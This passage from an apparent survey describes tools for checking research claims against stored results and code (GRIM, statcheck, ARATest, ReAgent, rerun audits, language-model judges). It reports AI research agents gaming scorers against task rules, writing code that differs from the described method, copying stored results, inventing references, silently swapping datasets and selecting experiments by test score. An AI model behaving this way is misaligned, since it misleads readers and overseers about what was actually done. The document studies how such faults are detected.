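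Brown and Heathers collected 260 psychology articles. Of the 71 with suitable data, 36 contained at least one impossible mean. An impossible mean shows that something is wrong but not what the right value is, so the researchers requested the data behind 21 articles. They received nine sets and found at least one reporting error in every case.

Accuracy in machine learning is also a whole number divided by a total. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) applies the same idea to models that sort items into two classes. The test checks whether any counts of correct positives and correct negatives could produce all the reported scores. *mlscorecheck* (2023), the paper that presents the software, gives an example with a test set of 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. An accuracy of 0.8464 is possible, because 81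 correct positives and 850 correct negatives produce it, but 0.8474 is impossible, because 932 correct answers give 0.8473 and 933 give 0.8482.

An impossible score can also reveal a flawed experiment. One paper on predicting premature birth reported an accuracy of 0.9447 on a dataset of 38 positive and 262 negative recordings. The researchers had split the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways of distributing the two classes among the five parts, and none could produce the reported scores. The scores would be possible if the test data also included artificial positive recordings, which the researchers had generated to balance the classes. Such recordings closely resemble the training data, so testing on them inflates the scores.

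Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used statcheck to test p-values instead of averages. The program works in four steps:

1. It converts the article to plain text.
2. It finds results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size.
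3. It recalculates the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
4. It compares the two p-values, allowing for rounding.

In this example, statcheck accepts "p < .05" even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055. The reported 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives .0498.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on eight psychology journals, where it found 258,105 p-values in 16,695 articles. It marked 9.7% of the p-values as inconsistent, and 49.6% of the articles had at least one inconsistency. In 12.9% of the articles, an inconsistency changed whether a result counted as statistically significant.

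These rates cover only the results that statcheck can detect. In 49 articles that other researchers had already checked by hand, it detected 67.5% of the results, missing mostly those in tables or with an extra statistic before the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, shows that the program misses a result if a semicolon replaces a comma. It also misidentifies some other statistics as chi-square tests. Böschen developed a rival extraction tool, but anyone can repeat these examples. Statcheck's reliance on a fixed reporting format also limits its use on AI-written machine learning papers, because few journals outside psychology follow that format.

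### What these checks miss when the outputs exist

A paper can pass both GRIM and statcheck and still contradict its result files. In the invented experiment, a paired t-test compares the two methods seed by seed, and the stored accuracies give t(2) = 3.27 and a p-value of .082. Statcheck would flag a draft that reported "t(2) = 3.27, p = .03". It would accept "t(2) = 5.10, p = .036", because a t of 5.10 does give that p-value, even though neither number matches the files.

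GRIM can reject an accuracy such as 82.0% only if the test set has fewer than 1,000 items, because a percentage reported to one decimal place is a proportion reported to three. Many machine-learning test sets are larger.

When statcheck finds a contradiction, it cannot show which number is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of someone typing a test statistic of 12.03 as 1.203, which makes a correct p-value look wrong. Anyone with the stored results can recalculate both numbers to find the error.

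### Recalculating from the stored results

To check a derived figure, a script takes the unrounded results, applies the formula that the claim implies, and rounds the answer to as many decimals as the paper gives. The same two means can support several correct figures:

| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 0.8141 − 0.8076 | 0.65 points |
| Relative gain in accuracy | 0.0065 / 0.8076 | 0.8% |
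| Reduction in errors | 0.0065 / (1 − 0.8076) | 3.4% |

An unqualified claim that the method "improves accuracy by 0.8%" is right as a relative gain but wrong as a gain in percentage points. The standard deviation of the method's three accuracies also depends on the formula. It is 0.56 points if the script divides by one less than the number of runs, and 0.46 points if it divides by the number of runs. Both formulas are common, so a checker that tests only one could reject a correct figure.

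Calculating from rounded figures adds uncertainty. The rounded means, 81.4% and 80.8%, differ by 0.6 points, not 0.65. Each mean could be off by up to 0.05 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 points. This rules out the draft's 1.5 points but doesn't confirm 0.6.

Someone also has to tell the script which runs to include. If the folder still holds three runs of the method from before a bug fix alongside three later ones, averaging all six would give a different mean, and the file names may not show which runs the paper refers to. Similarly, to check "beats every baseline", someone has to decide which methods count as baselines.

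### Turning a claim into a test

ARATest, a software library from October 2026, makes these choices explicit before calculating anything. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) adapts it from property-based testing, where a programmer states a rule that a program must always obey and then tests the rule on many inputs. For example, reversing a list twice should always restore the original.

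For each research claim, someone writes a declaration, which fixes three things:

- **The cases that count**, such as four named datasets.
- **The quantities to compare**, such as two methods' accuracies on each dataset.
- **The relation that must hold**, such as "greater than", including how to treat rounding.

In symbols, the declaration requires that

for every case x where P(x) is true, Q(x, O(x)) is true

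where P selects the cases, O looks up the quantities and Q tests the relation. ARATest reads the values from a structured research record that links each claim to its tables. A language model may write the declaration, but fixed code gives the verdict.

A claim about every case is violated if any case fails, and it holds if all of them pass. If no case fails but at least one can't be decided, the verdict is inconclusive. For example, if a table gives both methods 81.4%, the rounded scores don't show which is higher. A claim such as "better on at least four of six datasets" is violated only if three or more datasets fail. ARATest attaches the failing cases and their values to each violation, so anyone can repeat the check without the original files.

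He and colleagues show why the choice of cases matters with a claim from *LCA-on-the-Line*, a 2024 paper about predicting how well image classifiers handle unfamiliar kinds of images. One possible predictor is a model's ordinary accuracy on familiar images. Another is its LCA distance, which measures how far its answers are from the right ones in a tree of categories, so mistaking a cat for a dog counts less than mistaking it for a lorry. The paper claims that LCA distance is the better predictor on four named datasets. The table shows how strongly each predictor correlates with accuracy on the unfamiliar images:

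| Dataset | LCA distance | Ordinary accuracy | Covered by the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S | 0.903 | 0.275 | Yes |
| ImageNet-R | 0.883 | 0.140 | Yes |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.094 | Yes |
| ObjectNet | 0.956 | 0.522 | Yes |
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.582 | 0.980 | No |

LCA distance does better on the first four datasets and clearly worse on the fifth, ImageNet-v2. A declaration covering the whole table would wrongly return "violated", because the claim explicitly excludes ImageNet-v2. A declaration covering only the four named datasets returns that the claim holds. If the declaration also lists ImageNet-v2 as an excluded case, ARATest reports the reversal as a documented limit of the claim. If the paper had made the claim about unfamiliar images in general, ARATest would have treated the same reversal as an overclaim.

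### Three comparisons from the invented experiment

The same method can test statements that the agent might make about its six runs:

| Claim | Cases | Relation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method is better on every seed | Three pairs of runs with the same seed | The method's accuracy is higher | Holds, by 0.78, 0.91 and 0.26 points |
| The method is 1.5 points better on average | One case, made up of all six runs | The difference between the means rounds to 1.5 | Violated, because the difference is 0.65 |
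| Every run of the method beats every run of the baseline | Nine pairs, one for each combination of runs | The method's accuracy is higher | Violated, because 0.8094 is below 0.8112 |

The claim about the average has only one case because the mean is calculated from all the runs. If each seed were a separate case, the test would wrongly require a gain of 1.5 points on every seed.

An agent might write "the method consistently outperforms the baseline" and mean either the first or the third claim. Only one of them holds, so a checker cannot give a verdict until someone chooses between them. Even the claim that holds is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the two methods were equally good, the new one would still win on all three seeds one time in eight.

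### 40 verdicts from 243 claims

He et al. tried ARATest on 243 claims from 33 research records, most of which came from published machine-learning papers. An agent running GPT-6 Astra wrote a declaration for each claim or explained why it could not. A separate AI reviewer compared each declaration with the original claim before any test ran.

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| No faithful declaration fully linked to evidence | 189 |
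| Holds | 32 |
| Inconclusive | 14 |
| Violated | 8 |

ARATest could therefore test 54 claims (22%) and decide 40 (16%). For five of those 40, it only compared the claim with a summary already in the record.

Two of the eight violations were errors in published papers, and their authors confirmed both. In the first, Zhao, Hajishirzi and Cao (2024) wrote that APT, their method for shrinking and fine-tuning language models, trains one model 8.4 times faster than a rival technique. Their table gives training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. The 8.4 matches a table in the first public version of the paper, so it seems to be left over from that version. In the second, Knappe, Li and colleagues (2025) credited one of their methods with gains of 3.14 and 0.97 points on two sets of mathematics problems. Their table gives average gains of 2.44 and 0.91. The figures in the text seem to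 belong to the paper's other method.

Both errors were hard to notice because the tables did not contain the correct figures either. To get them, a reader would have had to divide one training time by another, or average a column of gains.

Two more violations were smaller mismatches in the source material. The other four came from the research records. The AI tool that compiled the records had swapped two column headings in one table and turned two cautious claims into strict ones. The fourth was a claim from the record's own analysis, which the paper never stated. Half of the violations were not errors in the research itself, so a violation is a reason to check the source but does not prove an error there.

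Half of the inconclusive verdicts were due to rounding. One claim gave a gain of 21.8 points, calculated as 79.1 minus 57.3. Because both scores are rounded, the true gain could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9, so the table neither confirms nor refutes 21.8. An agent's own result files usually have more decimals, so ARATest might decide a larger share of claims if the records included those files.

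Coverage could still be lower than 22% on new papers, because He and colleagues designed ARATest's catalogue of relations while studying these same claims. Of the 189 untested claims, 123 need a different kind of verification, such as a mathematical proof. Another 49 were too unclear to test, and 16 lacked usable evidence.

Explanations are also hard to turn into a declaration. Suppose the agent concludes that its method works because it reduces overfitting, where a model memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns. A declaration could test one consequence, such as a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Failing to find a smaller gap would count against the explanation, but finding one would not prove it, because the higher accuracy could still have another cause.

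### Finding 553 planted errors

To compare ARATest with language-model judges, He and colleagues planted errors in tables from two papers, producing 553 faulty tables. They either swapped the scores of a method and its baseline or changed one score enough to reverse a comparison, by a narrow or wider margin. Two judges, both running GPT-6 Luna, received the same tables and declared claims as ARATest, and one also had a calculator.

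| | ARATest | Judge | Judge with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found (of 553) | 553 | 342 | 319 |
| Correct verdicts (of 504 distinct inputs) | 504 | 458 | 385 |
| False alarms on 19 valid inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average time per check | 1.7 seconds | 15.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

ARATest's perfect score shows that its code works, but not that the declarations represent the papers' claims correctly. The researchers defined the right answers by exact arithmetic on the same declared claims that ARATest received, so a program without bugs should find every error.

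The judges' scores partly reflect a strict rule that counted an error as found only if the judge cited the altered comparison. In 127 of its 211 misses, the judge without a calculator correctly rejected the claim but cited a different failing comparison. Nearly half of the tables already had a failing comparison before the researchers altered them.

The count of correct verdicts is not a good measure either, because the claim was false in 485 of the 504 inputs. A judge that always answered "violated" would have scored 96%, more than either real judge. The 19 valid inputs are too few to measure false alarms well. A judge that wrongly rejected 10% of valid claims would still have about a one-in-seven chance of accepting all 19.

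The test also provides little evidence about whether a calculator helps, because the judge used it on only 44 inputs and 37 of those attempts failed by exceeding a length limit.

Still, ARATest has the practical advantage of giving the same verdict every time. When He and colleagues ran the judge without a calculator five times on each of the 504 inputs, its verdict was consistent on only 396.

### When the declaration misstates the claim

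A faulty declaration can make a false claim pass. In the invented draft, the claim "1.5 points better on average" is false, but it gets the verdict "holds" if the declaration tests only whether the method's mean is higher than the baseline's.

Agents do make this kind of mistake. With an earlier, smaller catalogue of relations, the agent wrote 24 declarations, and the AI reviewer accepted 18 as faithful. Five of the other six had been withdrawn because they changed the claim, for instance by replacing a specific ratio with a simple inequality. The researchers acknowledge that even their demonstration with LCA distance tests only part of the recorded claim, which also requires each correlation to be above 0.7.

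A declaration can also leave out inconvenient cases. Suppose the agent had tested a second baseline with a mean accuracy of 0.8160, above the new method's 0.8141. The claim "beats every baseline" would still pass if the declaration listed only the first baseline. ARATest would not detect the omission, but a reviewer could by comparing the declaration with the full list of runs.

A tolerance that is too wide has a similar effect. He and colleagues took 24 of their planted errors in scores with two decimals and checked them again with wider tolerances. ARATest found all 24 with a tolerance of 0.005, but with 0.02 it found only the six where the researchers had swapped two scores.

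AI reviewers checked all the declarations in the study, and no human expert did, so it is unclear how many of the declarations people would accept as faithful. He and colleagues intend the research agent to write the declaration when it states the claim, but by then it has usually seen the results and could choose cases that favour its method. If it wrote the declaration before running the experiments, it could not tailor the test to the outcome, and a reviewer could compare any later version with the original.

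## Re-running the code and comparing it with the described method

Recalculating a claim from stored results works only if those results exist and came from a real experiment. If the old files are missing or doubtful, running the code again produces new results. They are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% release code but only 38% release random seeds and execution traces. If the six runs in the invented experiment had saved nothing, anyone with the code could still retrain the models and calculate the mean.

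Re-running the code can also expose a false record. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) built a small research folder around each of 74 correct scientific programs, with the program's inputs, a run log, a results file and a report. Dong then made a faulty copy of each folder. In 49 copies, the files contradicted one another. In the other 25, the log, results file and report all gave the same wrong value, off by either a factor of 1,000 or 5%. A program that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 contradictions but none of the 25 consistent errors. Re-running the code doesn't rely on the log, so it can catch consistent errors. It missed four faults, all in outputs close to zero.

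Re-running faulty code can reproduce the reported figure, and some code doesn't run the experiment at all. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) tested agents on reproducing 60 published tables and counted "copied results" as a separate kind of failure because some agents' scripts returned values already stored in the repository instead of calculating them.

### How ReAgent audits a repository

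ReAgent, which *Beyond the Text* introduced in September 2026, audits a repository in six steps:

1. ReAgent turns each claim in the paper into a structured record, called a claim contract. The record holds the type of claim, the components and datasets involved, the metric, the settings, the reported result and its location in the paper.
2. It surveys the repository, starting with the README, the configuration files and the scripts that launch experiments. It then reads the code relevant to the claims.
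3. It links each claim to the code, data and settings that should support it. Missing components and conflicting settings come to light here.
4. For each claim that needs a run, it sets an execution target, which lists the resources required, the expected output and the evidence to collect.
5. One agent installs the software, downloads the data and launches the experiment. The system stores the commands, logs, configurations and timestamps.
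6. A second agent reviews the evidence. If there is too little, it changes the plan and requests another run, until every claim has enough evidence or the budget runs out.

In the invented experiment, the contract for the 82.0% would list the method, the mean accuracy, the three seeds and the equal training time claimed in the draft. In step 3, the checker should find that the configuration file gives the method twice as many passes through the data as the baseline. The run in step 5 should give a mean near 81.4%.

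Code often fails to start for trivial reasons, so ReAgent is allowed to correct a file path or an environment setting, but not to change the experimental method or the algorithm. Without that limit, an agent with access to the target value could keep editing the code until the output matched it.

It is not always clear whether a change to the code is a repair or a change of method. Artisan, the system described in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, tried to reproduce a table of p-values that the researchers had corrected for multiple testing. The released code saved the values before correcting them, and Artisan's first script used these uncorrected values. Artisan then added the correction itself, and the output matched the table. The published figures were probably right, but the released code did not save them, so a reader would need to know about the added correction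 as well as the match.

ReAgent gives each claim that it tests by running code one of four outcomes. *Beyond the Text* does not define them formally, but its use of the labels suggests these meanings:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Matched | The run supports the reported result |
| Mismatched | A proper run gives a different result |
| Blocked | Missing or unusable files prevent a proper run |
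| Not Reproduced | The attempts end without a result that supports the claim |

One case shows why Blocked needs its own label. A report gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 32.24, from a procedure that used seven seeds. PSNR measures how closely a processed image matches the original, and higher is better. ReAgent found that the code agreed with the described method, but it could run only the final evaluation stage, which gave 30.66.

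The rest of the procedure needed a checkpoint, a file of trained model weights. The repository contained a file with the right name, "PFCNet.pth", but it was a web page, perhaps because someone had saved a failed download. ReAgent therefore marked the claim as Blocked. The 30.66 came from only part of the procedure, so it is not evidence against the 32.24, but no run supports the 32.24 either.

### 33 matching results, eight from a different method

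ReAgent's developers tested it on the output of AutoSOTA, an automated research system that Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSOTA*, built to improve existing AI models. AutoSOTA's public release contains 188 repositories, each with a report that an agent wrote. The developers excluded 92 of them as unverifiable:

- 79 lacked a dataset or checkpoint.
- 10 lacked source code.
- 3 lacked a report.

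Nearly half of the repositories were therefore impossible to audit, and the results describe only the other 96.

Thirty-three of those 96 reproduced their reported figures, but in eight of the 33, the code did not do what the report described. A rerun alone would have passed all eight. ReAgent caught seven by reading the code.

Of all 96 repositories, 28 had at least one mismatch of this kind. The most common mismatch, found in ten repositories, was an algorithm that differed substantially from its description. Seven repositories let test data or labels leak into training or tuning, and only one had hard-coded results. One report stated that propensity-feature augmentation, which gives a model each patient's estimated chance of receiving a treatment, had cut the error in estimating treatment effects from 0.1829 to 0.1539. However, the evaluation code used a different technique.

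To establish the right answers, the developers had three Claude models search each repository for mismatches between code and report. Three of the developers then checked every candidate mismatch and settled disagreements by discussion. They also inspected the repositories where the models had found nothing. For the reruns, agents repeated the experiments in isolated environments, and people examined the records. When a rerun failed, they looked for the reason and repeated the experiment by hand if necessary.

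The developers compared ReAgent with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and with Static-Audit, which they adapted from an older tool for finding methodological flaws. All three used GPT-5.4. The repository counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | ReAgent | Codex | Static-Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories with mismatches found (of 28) | 23 | 19 | 28 |
| Sound repositories wrongly flagged (of 68) | 16 | 47 | 66 |
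| Correct verdict on the code | 78.1% | 41.7% | 31.3% |
| Experiments run to completion | 76.0% | 60.4% | Not applicable |
| Correct verdict on the rerun | 90.6% | 79.2% | Not applicable |
| Both verdicts correct | 70.8% | 35.4% | Not applicable |

ReAgent got both verdicts right twice as often as Codex, but Codex did worse than an auditor would have by always answering "the code matches the report, but the figures don't reproduce". That answer would have been right on both counts for 43 of the 96 repositories, or 45%. Codex fell short of this mainly because it flagged most of the sound repositories. It also took shortcuts. One report gave a score of 99.42 for a classifier, and ReAgent obtained the same score by running the official evaluation. Codex ran a simplified version to save computing time and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the improvement.

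One weakness of ReAgent's own figures is that its developers decided the right answers for the test. If ReAgent found a real mismatch that they had overlooked, the table counts it as a false alarm. Another weakness, which favours ReAgent, is that a verdict counts as correct if the repository has any mismatch, even when ReAgent flagged the wrong one.

### How much difference to tolerate

A rerun rarely gives exactly the same score when an experiment involves chance, so the checker needs a tolerance. In their Chain-of-Evidence audit, from May 2026, Meng and colleagues ran the official scoring program five times on each agent's solution. They accepted the reported score if its relative difference from the average was no more than

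max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)

where s̄ is the mean of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation. A score that barely varies between runs gets a tolerance of 1%, and a noisier one gets more.

One AutoResearchClaw paper, on scheduling database transactions, reported a score of 3,311, but the reruns averaged 3,214. The paper failed because the difference of 97, or 3.0% of the mean, was slightly more than the allowed three standard deviations. The standard deviation must therefore have been below about 32.

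Even with a margin of three standard deviations, this test will sometimes reject an honestly reported score, because five runs give only a rough estimate of σ and the reported score may come from a single noisy run. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this will happen about one time in 20 on a noisy task.

Meng and colleagues confirmed 13 cases where a paper used the right metric but gave the wrong value. In nine, the gap was under 5%, which chance could produce. But the errors consistently made the papers look better than the reruns, and chance would have made some look worse, so noise alone doesn't explain the failures. An agent that tries many versions and reports the highest score would produce this pattern, because the highest score is usually partly luck.

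A tolerance can also be too loose for the claim. In the invented experiment, the method's true mean is 81.41%, so a 1% tolerance allows an error of 0.8 percentage points. The draft's 82.0% is only 0.6 points too high and would pass even against a perfect rerun. The baseline's 80.5% would pass too, but together the two figures give a gain of 1.5 points, more than double the rerun's 0.65. When a paper claims an improvement, the checker should test the improvement itself, and here the reported gain would clearly fail.

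Very small numbers need particular care. Re-execution missed four faults in Dong's experiment because the comparison used the default settings of a common Python function. By default, the function accepts any difference up to 10⁻⁸, whatever the size of the numbers. If the correct result is 2 × 10⁻¹² and the report gives 2 × 10⁻⁹, the report is wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still passes.

Analyses that involve no randomness need almost no tolerance for differences between the reproduced and published results. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents reproduced the main estimates of published empirical studies, mostly by rewriting the original code in another programming language. The rules allowed a difference of 15%, but the actual differences were no larger than the rounding in the published tables.

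### Four checks on 75 papers

The mismatch between the transaction-scheduling paper and its code was a more serious problem than the paper's score. The paper described a system called STAR, which used a compact number code to detect conflicts and a quick estimate in place of the full simulator. The submitted code instead used ordinary Python sets and called the full simulator at every step.

Meng and colleagues found this because their audit tests four things separately:

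- **Score:** does the submitted solution achieve the reported score when the researchers run it again?
- **Task rules:** does the code solve the task without exploiting the scoring program?
- **References:** does every entry in the bibliography correspond to a real publication?
- **Method:** does the paper describe the algorithm that the code contains?

Five research systems, all using the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computer-systems problems.

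| System | Score reproduced | Task rules broken | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

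Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the system with the best results, and designed it to meet the standard that the audit tests. They also adapted the four rival systems to the tasks, and they acknowledge that the original developers might have obtained better results with them.

AI Scientist-v2 was particularly ill-suited to these tasks because it is designed to train machine-learning models. In most of its first runs, it trained neural networks instead of solving the problems, so the researchers rewrote its goals and many of its prompts. They also put the official scoring program into its starting code. The agent copied that pattern and tuned its solutions against the scorer, which the rules forbid. Meng and colleagues attribute most of the ten violations to this poor fit.

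The adaptation also affected the comparison between method and code. The system's writing model described a solution selected by a language model, while the researchers extracted the highest-scoring solution for the audit. The two solutions used different algorithms in all 15 runs. Meng and colleagues recommend leaving AI Scientist-v2 out of comparisons on task rules and method, but they consider its score results valid. Since the score check also compares the paper with the extracted solution, its result of 5 of 12 deserves some caution too.

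In the other four systems' papers, the audit found 95 mismatches between method and code. In 49 of them, the code left out a component or only partly implemented it. In another 37, the code used a different kind of algorithm than the paper described. One DeepScientist paper described an evolutionary search over 27 generations in which a language model proposed solutions, but its code was a fixed procedure with no language model. ScientistOne's only failure on this check was similar. The remaining nine mismatches, all from AutoResearchClaw, involved undisclosed code, such as a hidden switch that chose between several algorithms when the paper presented only one.

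Papers with zeros in the table may still have faults. Language models judged by majority vote whether each solution followed the task rules and whether its code matched the described method. People reviewed every flag on scores, task rules and references, but only a sample of the method verdicts, and nobody searched systematically for missed faults. At least two violations are missing from the table. On a task about arranging data tables, one AI-Researcher solution raised its score by moving values between columns, and the judges flagged it. One DeepScientist solution and one ScientistOne solution did the same, but only two of the five judges flagged DeepScientist's and only one flagged ScientistOne's, so both systems have a zero for broken rules.

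### Cost, randomness and hardware

Reading code takes less time and computing power than repeating a long experiment. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) audited 133 tables and figures from 36 accepted papers, giving their agents 30 minutes for each result. The agents could not fully reproduce 68 of the 133 because time or computing resources were limited, but for six of those 68 they still found faults in the code or data that the papers' authors needed to fix or explain.

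The audit raised 20 issues, 14 of them about missing code. The researchers eventually closed all 20, but the agent had recommended closing six of them after confirming only that the authors had supplied the missing code, without a full rerun. Code for 48 results ran successfully, but three of those results still needed attention because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

Even these limited audits used a lot of computing. In repeat audits of ten of the papers, the agents processed an average of about 25 million tokens (word fragments) per paper. *ReproRepo* (2026) reports much cheaper audits, which cost $1.26 to $1.53 on average and used about a million tokens each for one group of papers. *Position* (2026) describes checking code against papers as unlikely to be practical for conference reviewers because of the work and computing involved. It suggests that a server could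 run submitted code while a language model looks for hard-coded outputs.

A checker can reduce random variation by fixing the seeds and software versions. For the agent-written programs in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), training again with the same library versions reproduced the recorded scores. But *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) warns that the same code can give different results even with the same data and computing environment.

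One of the five tasks in the audit by Meng and colleagues includes running time in its score, so a faster computer gives a better result. They left that task out of the score check, so the table shows 12 papers per system instead of 15. For tasks like this, a checker could run the method and the baseline on the same machine and compare their relative speeds, although different hardware may favour different methods.

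The agents that rerun the code also make mistakes. For *ReproBridge* (2026), two people reviewed 409 attempts to reproduce results from eight machine-learning papers and found 33 of the outcomes invalid. After the researchers refined the papers' code and files to make the results easier to reproduce, only six of 409 were invalid. Verdicts can also vary between attempts. Dong and colleagues repeated their audit three times on the same 39 results, and the agent requested action from the papers' authors for 22, 25 and 21 of them.

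Instructions from a paper's authors can save time but hide a fault. In the same study, one set of instructions called for building a table from saved results. In all three audits that included them, the agents did this and never reran the experiment. In an audit without them, an agent traced the numbers back to the original datasets and read the code that had generated the data. Its recalculated table matched the paper, but the code used a different threshold from the one the paper described.

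## Using a language model as the checker

A rule-based checker leaves most of a paper's numbers unresolved and can't compare the method section with the code. A language-model judge, which is a language model asked to decide whether evidence supports a claim, can attempt both tasks. But its verdict is also a model's description of results, so it is more reliable than the paper only if the judge read evidence that the paper leaves out and interpreted it correctly.

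A judge that reads only the invented draft has no evidence against the 82.0% figure. If it also sees the matching entry from the result files, it can detect that the figure comes from a single seed. With the whole folder and permission to run code, it can recalculate the mean and find the unequal training. Researchers have tested all three arrangements.

### Reading only the paper

The Agents4Science conference also had AI reviewers. Chen and colleagues compared the AI reviews with the *FABSCORE* audit of papers and code, which had flagged 1,027 claims in 38 of the conference's papers. A language model judged whether the reviews raised a concern about each of these claims. They did so for 142 of them (13.8%).

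The reviewers did best on data faults, where they questioned 14 of 27 claims. They questioned 38 of the 117 claims where the reported value differed from the code's output, but only 90 of the 883 where the code ran a different experiment from the one in the paper. Of the 49 reviews that questioned at least one flagged claim, 63% did so because the paper contradicted itself, and only two pointed to a mismatch between text and code.

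The 13.8% figure probably understates how often a reviewer noticed a problem with a paper. Many flagged claims share a single cause, and a reviewer who objects to one of them still misses the rest. But a reviewer who reads only the text cannot tell which results are affected, and many of the experiment faults don't show in the text.

### Tests for four research pitfalls

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source research systems for bad research practice and then tested whether a language model could detect it. The systems were AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, which takes a project from literature review to finished report. The researchers invented a task that no model could have seen in its training data, in which a program has to accept or reject sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three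 triangles". Because they controlled the data, they could design a separate test for each of four pitfalls.

One pitfall is choosing easy test data. The researchers offered each system 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under random names, listed the best previous score on each, and asked it to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the 945 runs where it made a choice. AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its picks from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when the researchers withheld the previous scores.

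Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training. They reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method without leakage should not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. They ran each system 20 times and found no leakage, but they found undisclosed changes to the data. AI Scientist-v2 reported test accuracies of 100% in three runs and 97% in a fourth, after using a reduced or synthetic dataset instead of the one supplied. Agent Laboratory made similar changes in two runs and disclosed neither in its papers.

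To test for misuse of metrics, the researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many different colours. They altered the test labels so that one measure came out lower. Neither Agent Laboratory nor AI Scientist-v2 consistently picked the measure with the higher score. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was lower. AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead.

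Both systems did fall into the fourth pitfall, post-hoc selection, which means trying many experiments and keeping the one with the best test score. Each system uses a language model to choose the most promising experiment. The researchers gave each model five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training data, the validation data (used for choosing between versions) and the test data. They then reversed the test scores, so the experiment that was best on training and validation data had the worst test score. The table shows how often each system chose the experiments that were best and worst on training and validation data, over 200 trials per condition.

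| System and choice | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best experiment | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst experiment | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2, best experiment | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist-v2, worst experiment | 0.0% | 49.0% |

If the test scores had no influence, the two columns would be nearly the same. Choosing experiments by their test scores inflates the reported result, and a reader who never sees the rejected experiments can't tell.

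Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. But both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer agents.

### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues next had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, inexpensive model from Google, look for the pitfalls in finished projects. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. In the table, "found" is the share of faulty projects the model flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound projects it flagged.

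| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Found | False alarms | Accuracy, with logs and code | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test data | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 47% | 44% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

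Guessing would be right half the time, so the papers barely helped the model. With the logs and code, its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect judge scores 1.

Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers built the test. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real projects, so they inserted them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code and logs. If they left the paper unchanged, nothing in it could have revealed the leakage. Accuracy rose by 34.5 points for leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse, but by only 15 to 16.5 points for the other two pitfalls. Those smaller gains are probably a better guide to what logs and code add in practice.

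The remaining false alarms would also be a serious problem outside a balanced test. Suppose 20 of 100 projects contain a fault. At the overall rates, the judge would flag about 16 of those 20, but also 24 of the 80 sound projects, so 60% of its flags would be wrong. A stronger model would probably do better. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers, and their results support this even if the judge that reads the files is unreliable.

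### Showing the model three possible sources

A full set of logs can be too long for a model to read closely, so another approach is to retrieve only the entries that might support a claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 5.5. For each number, the model received the surrounding text, the three stored values that matched best, and the guide written for the human annotators. It chose one of the same four labels the annotators used. It could not open any files, and it did not see the labels the annotators had assigned or the result from the team's deterministic checker.

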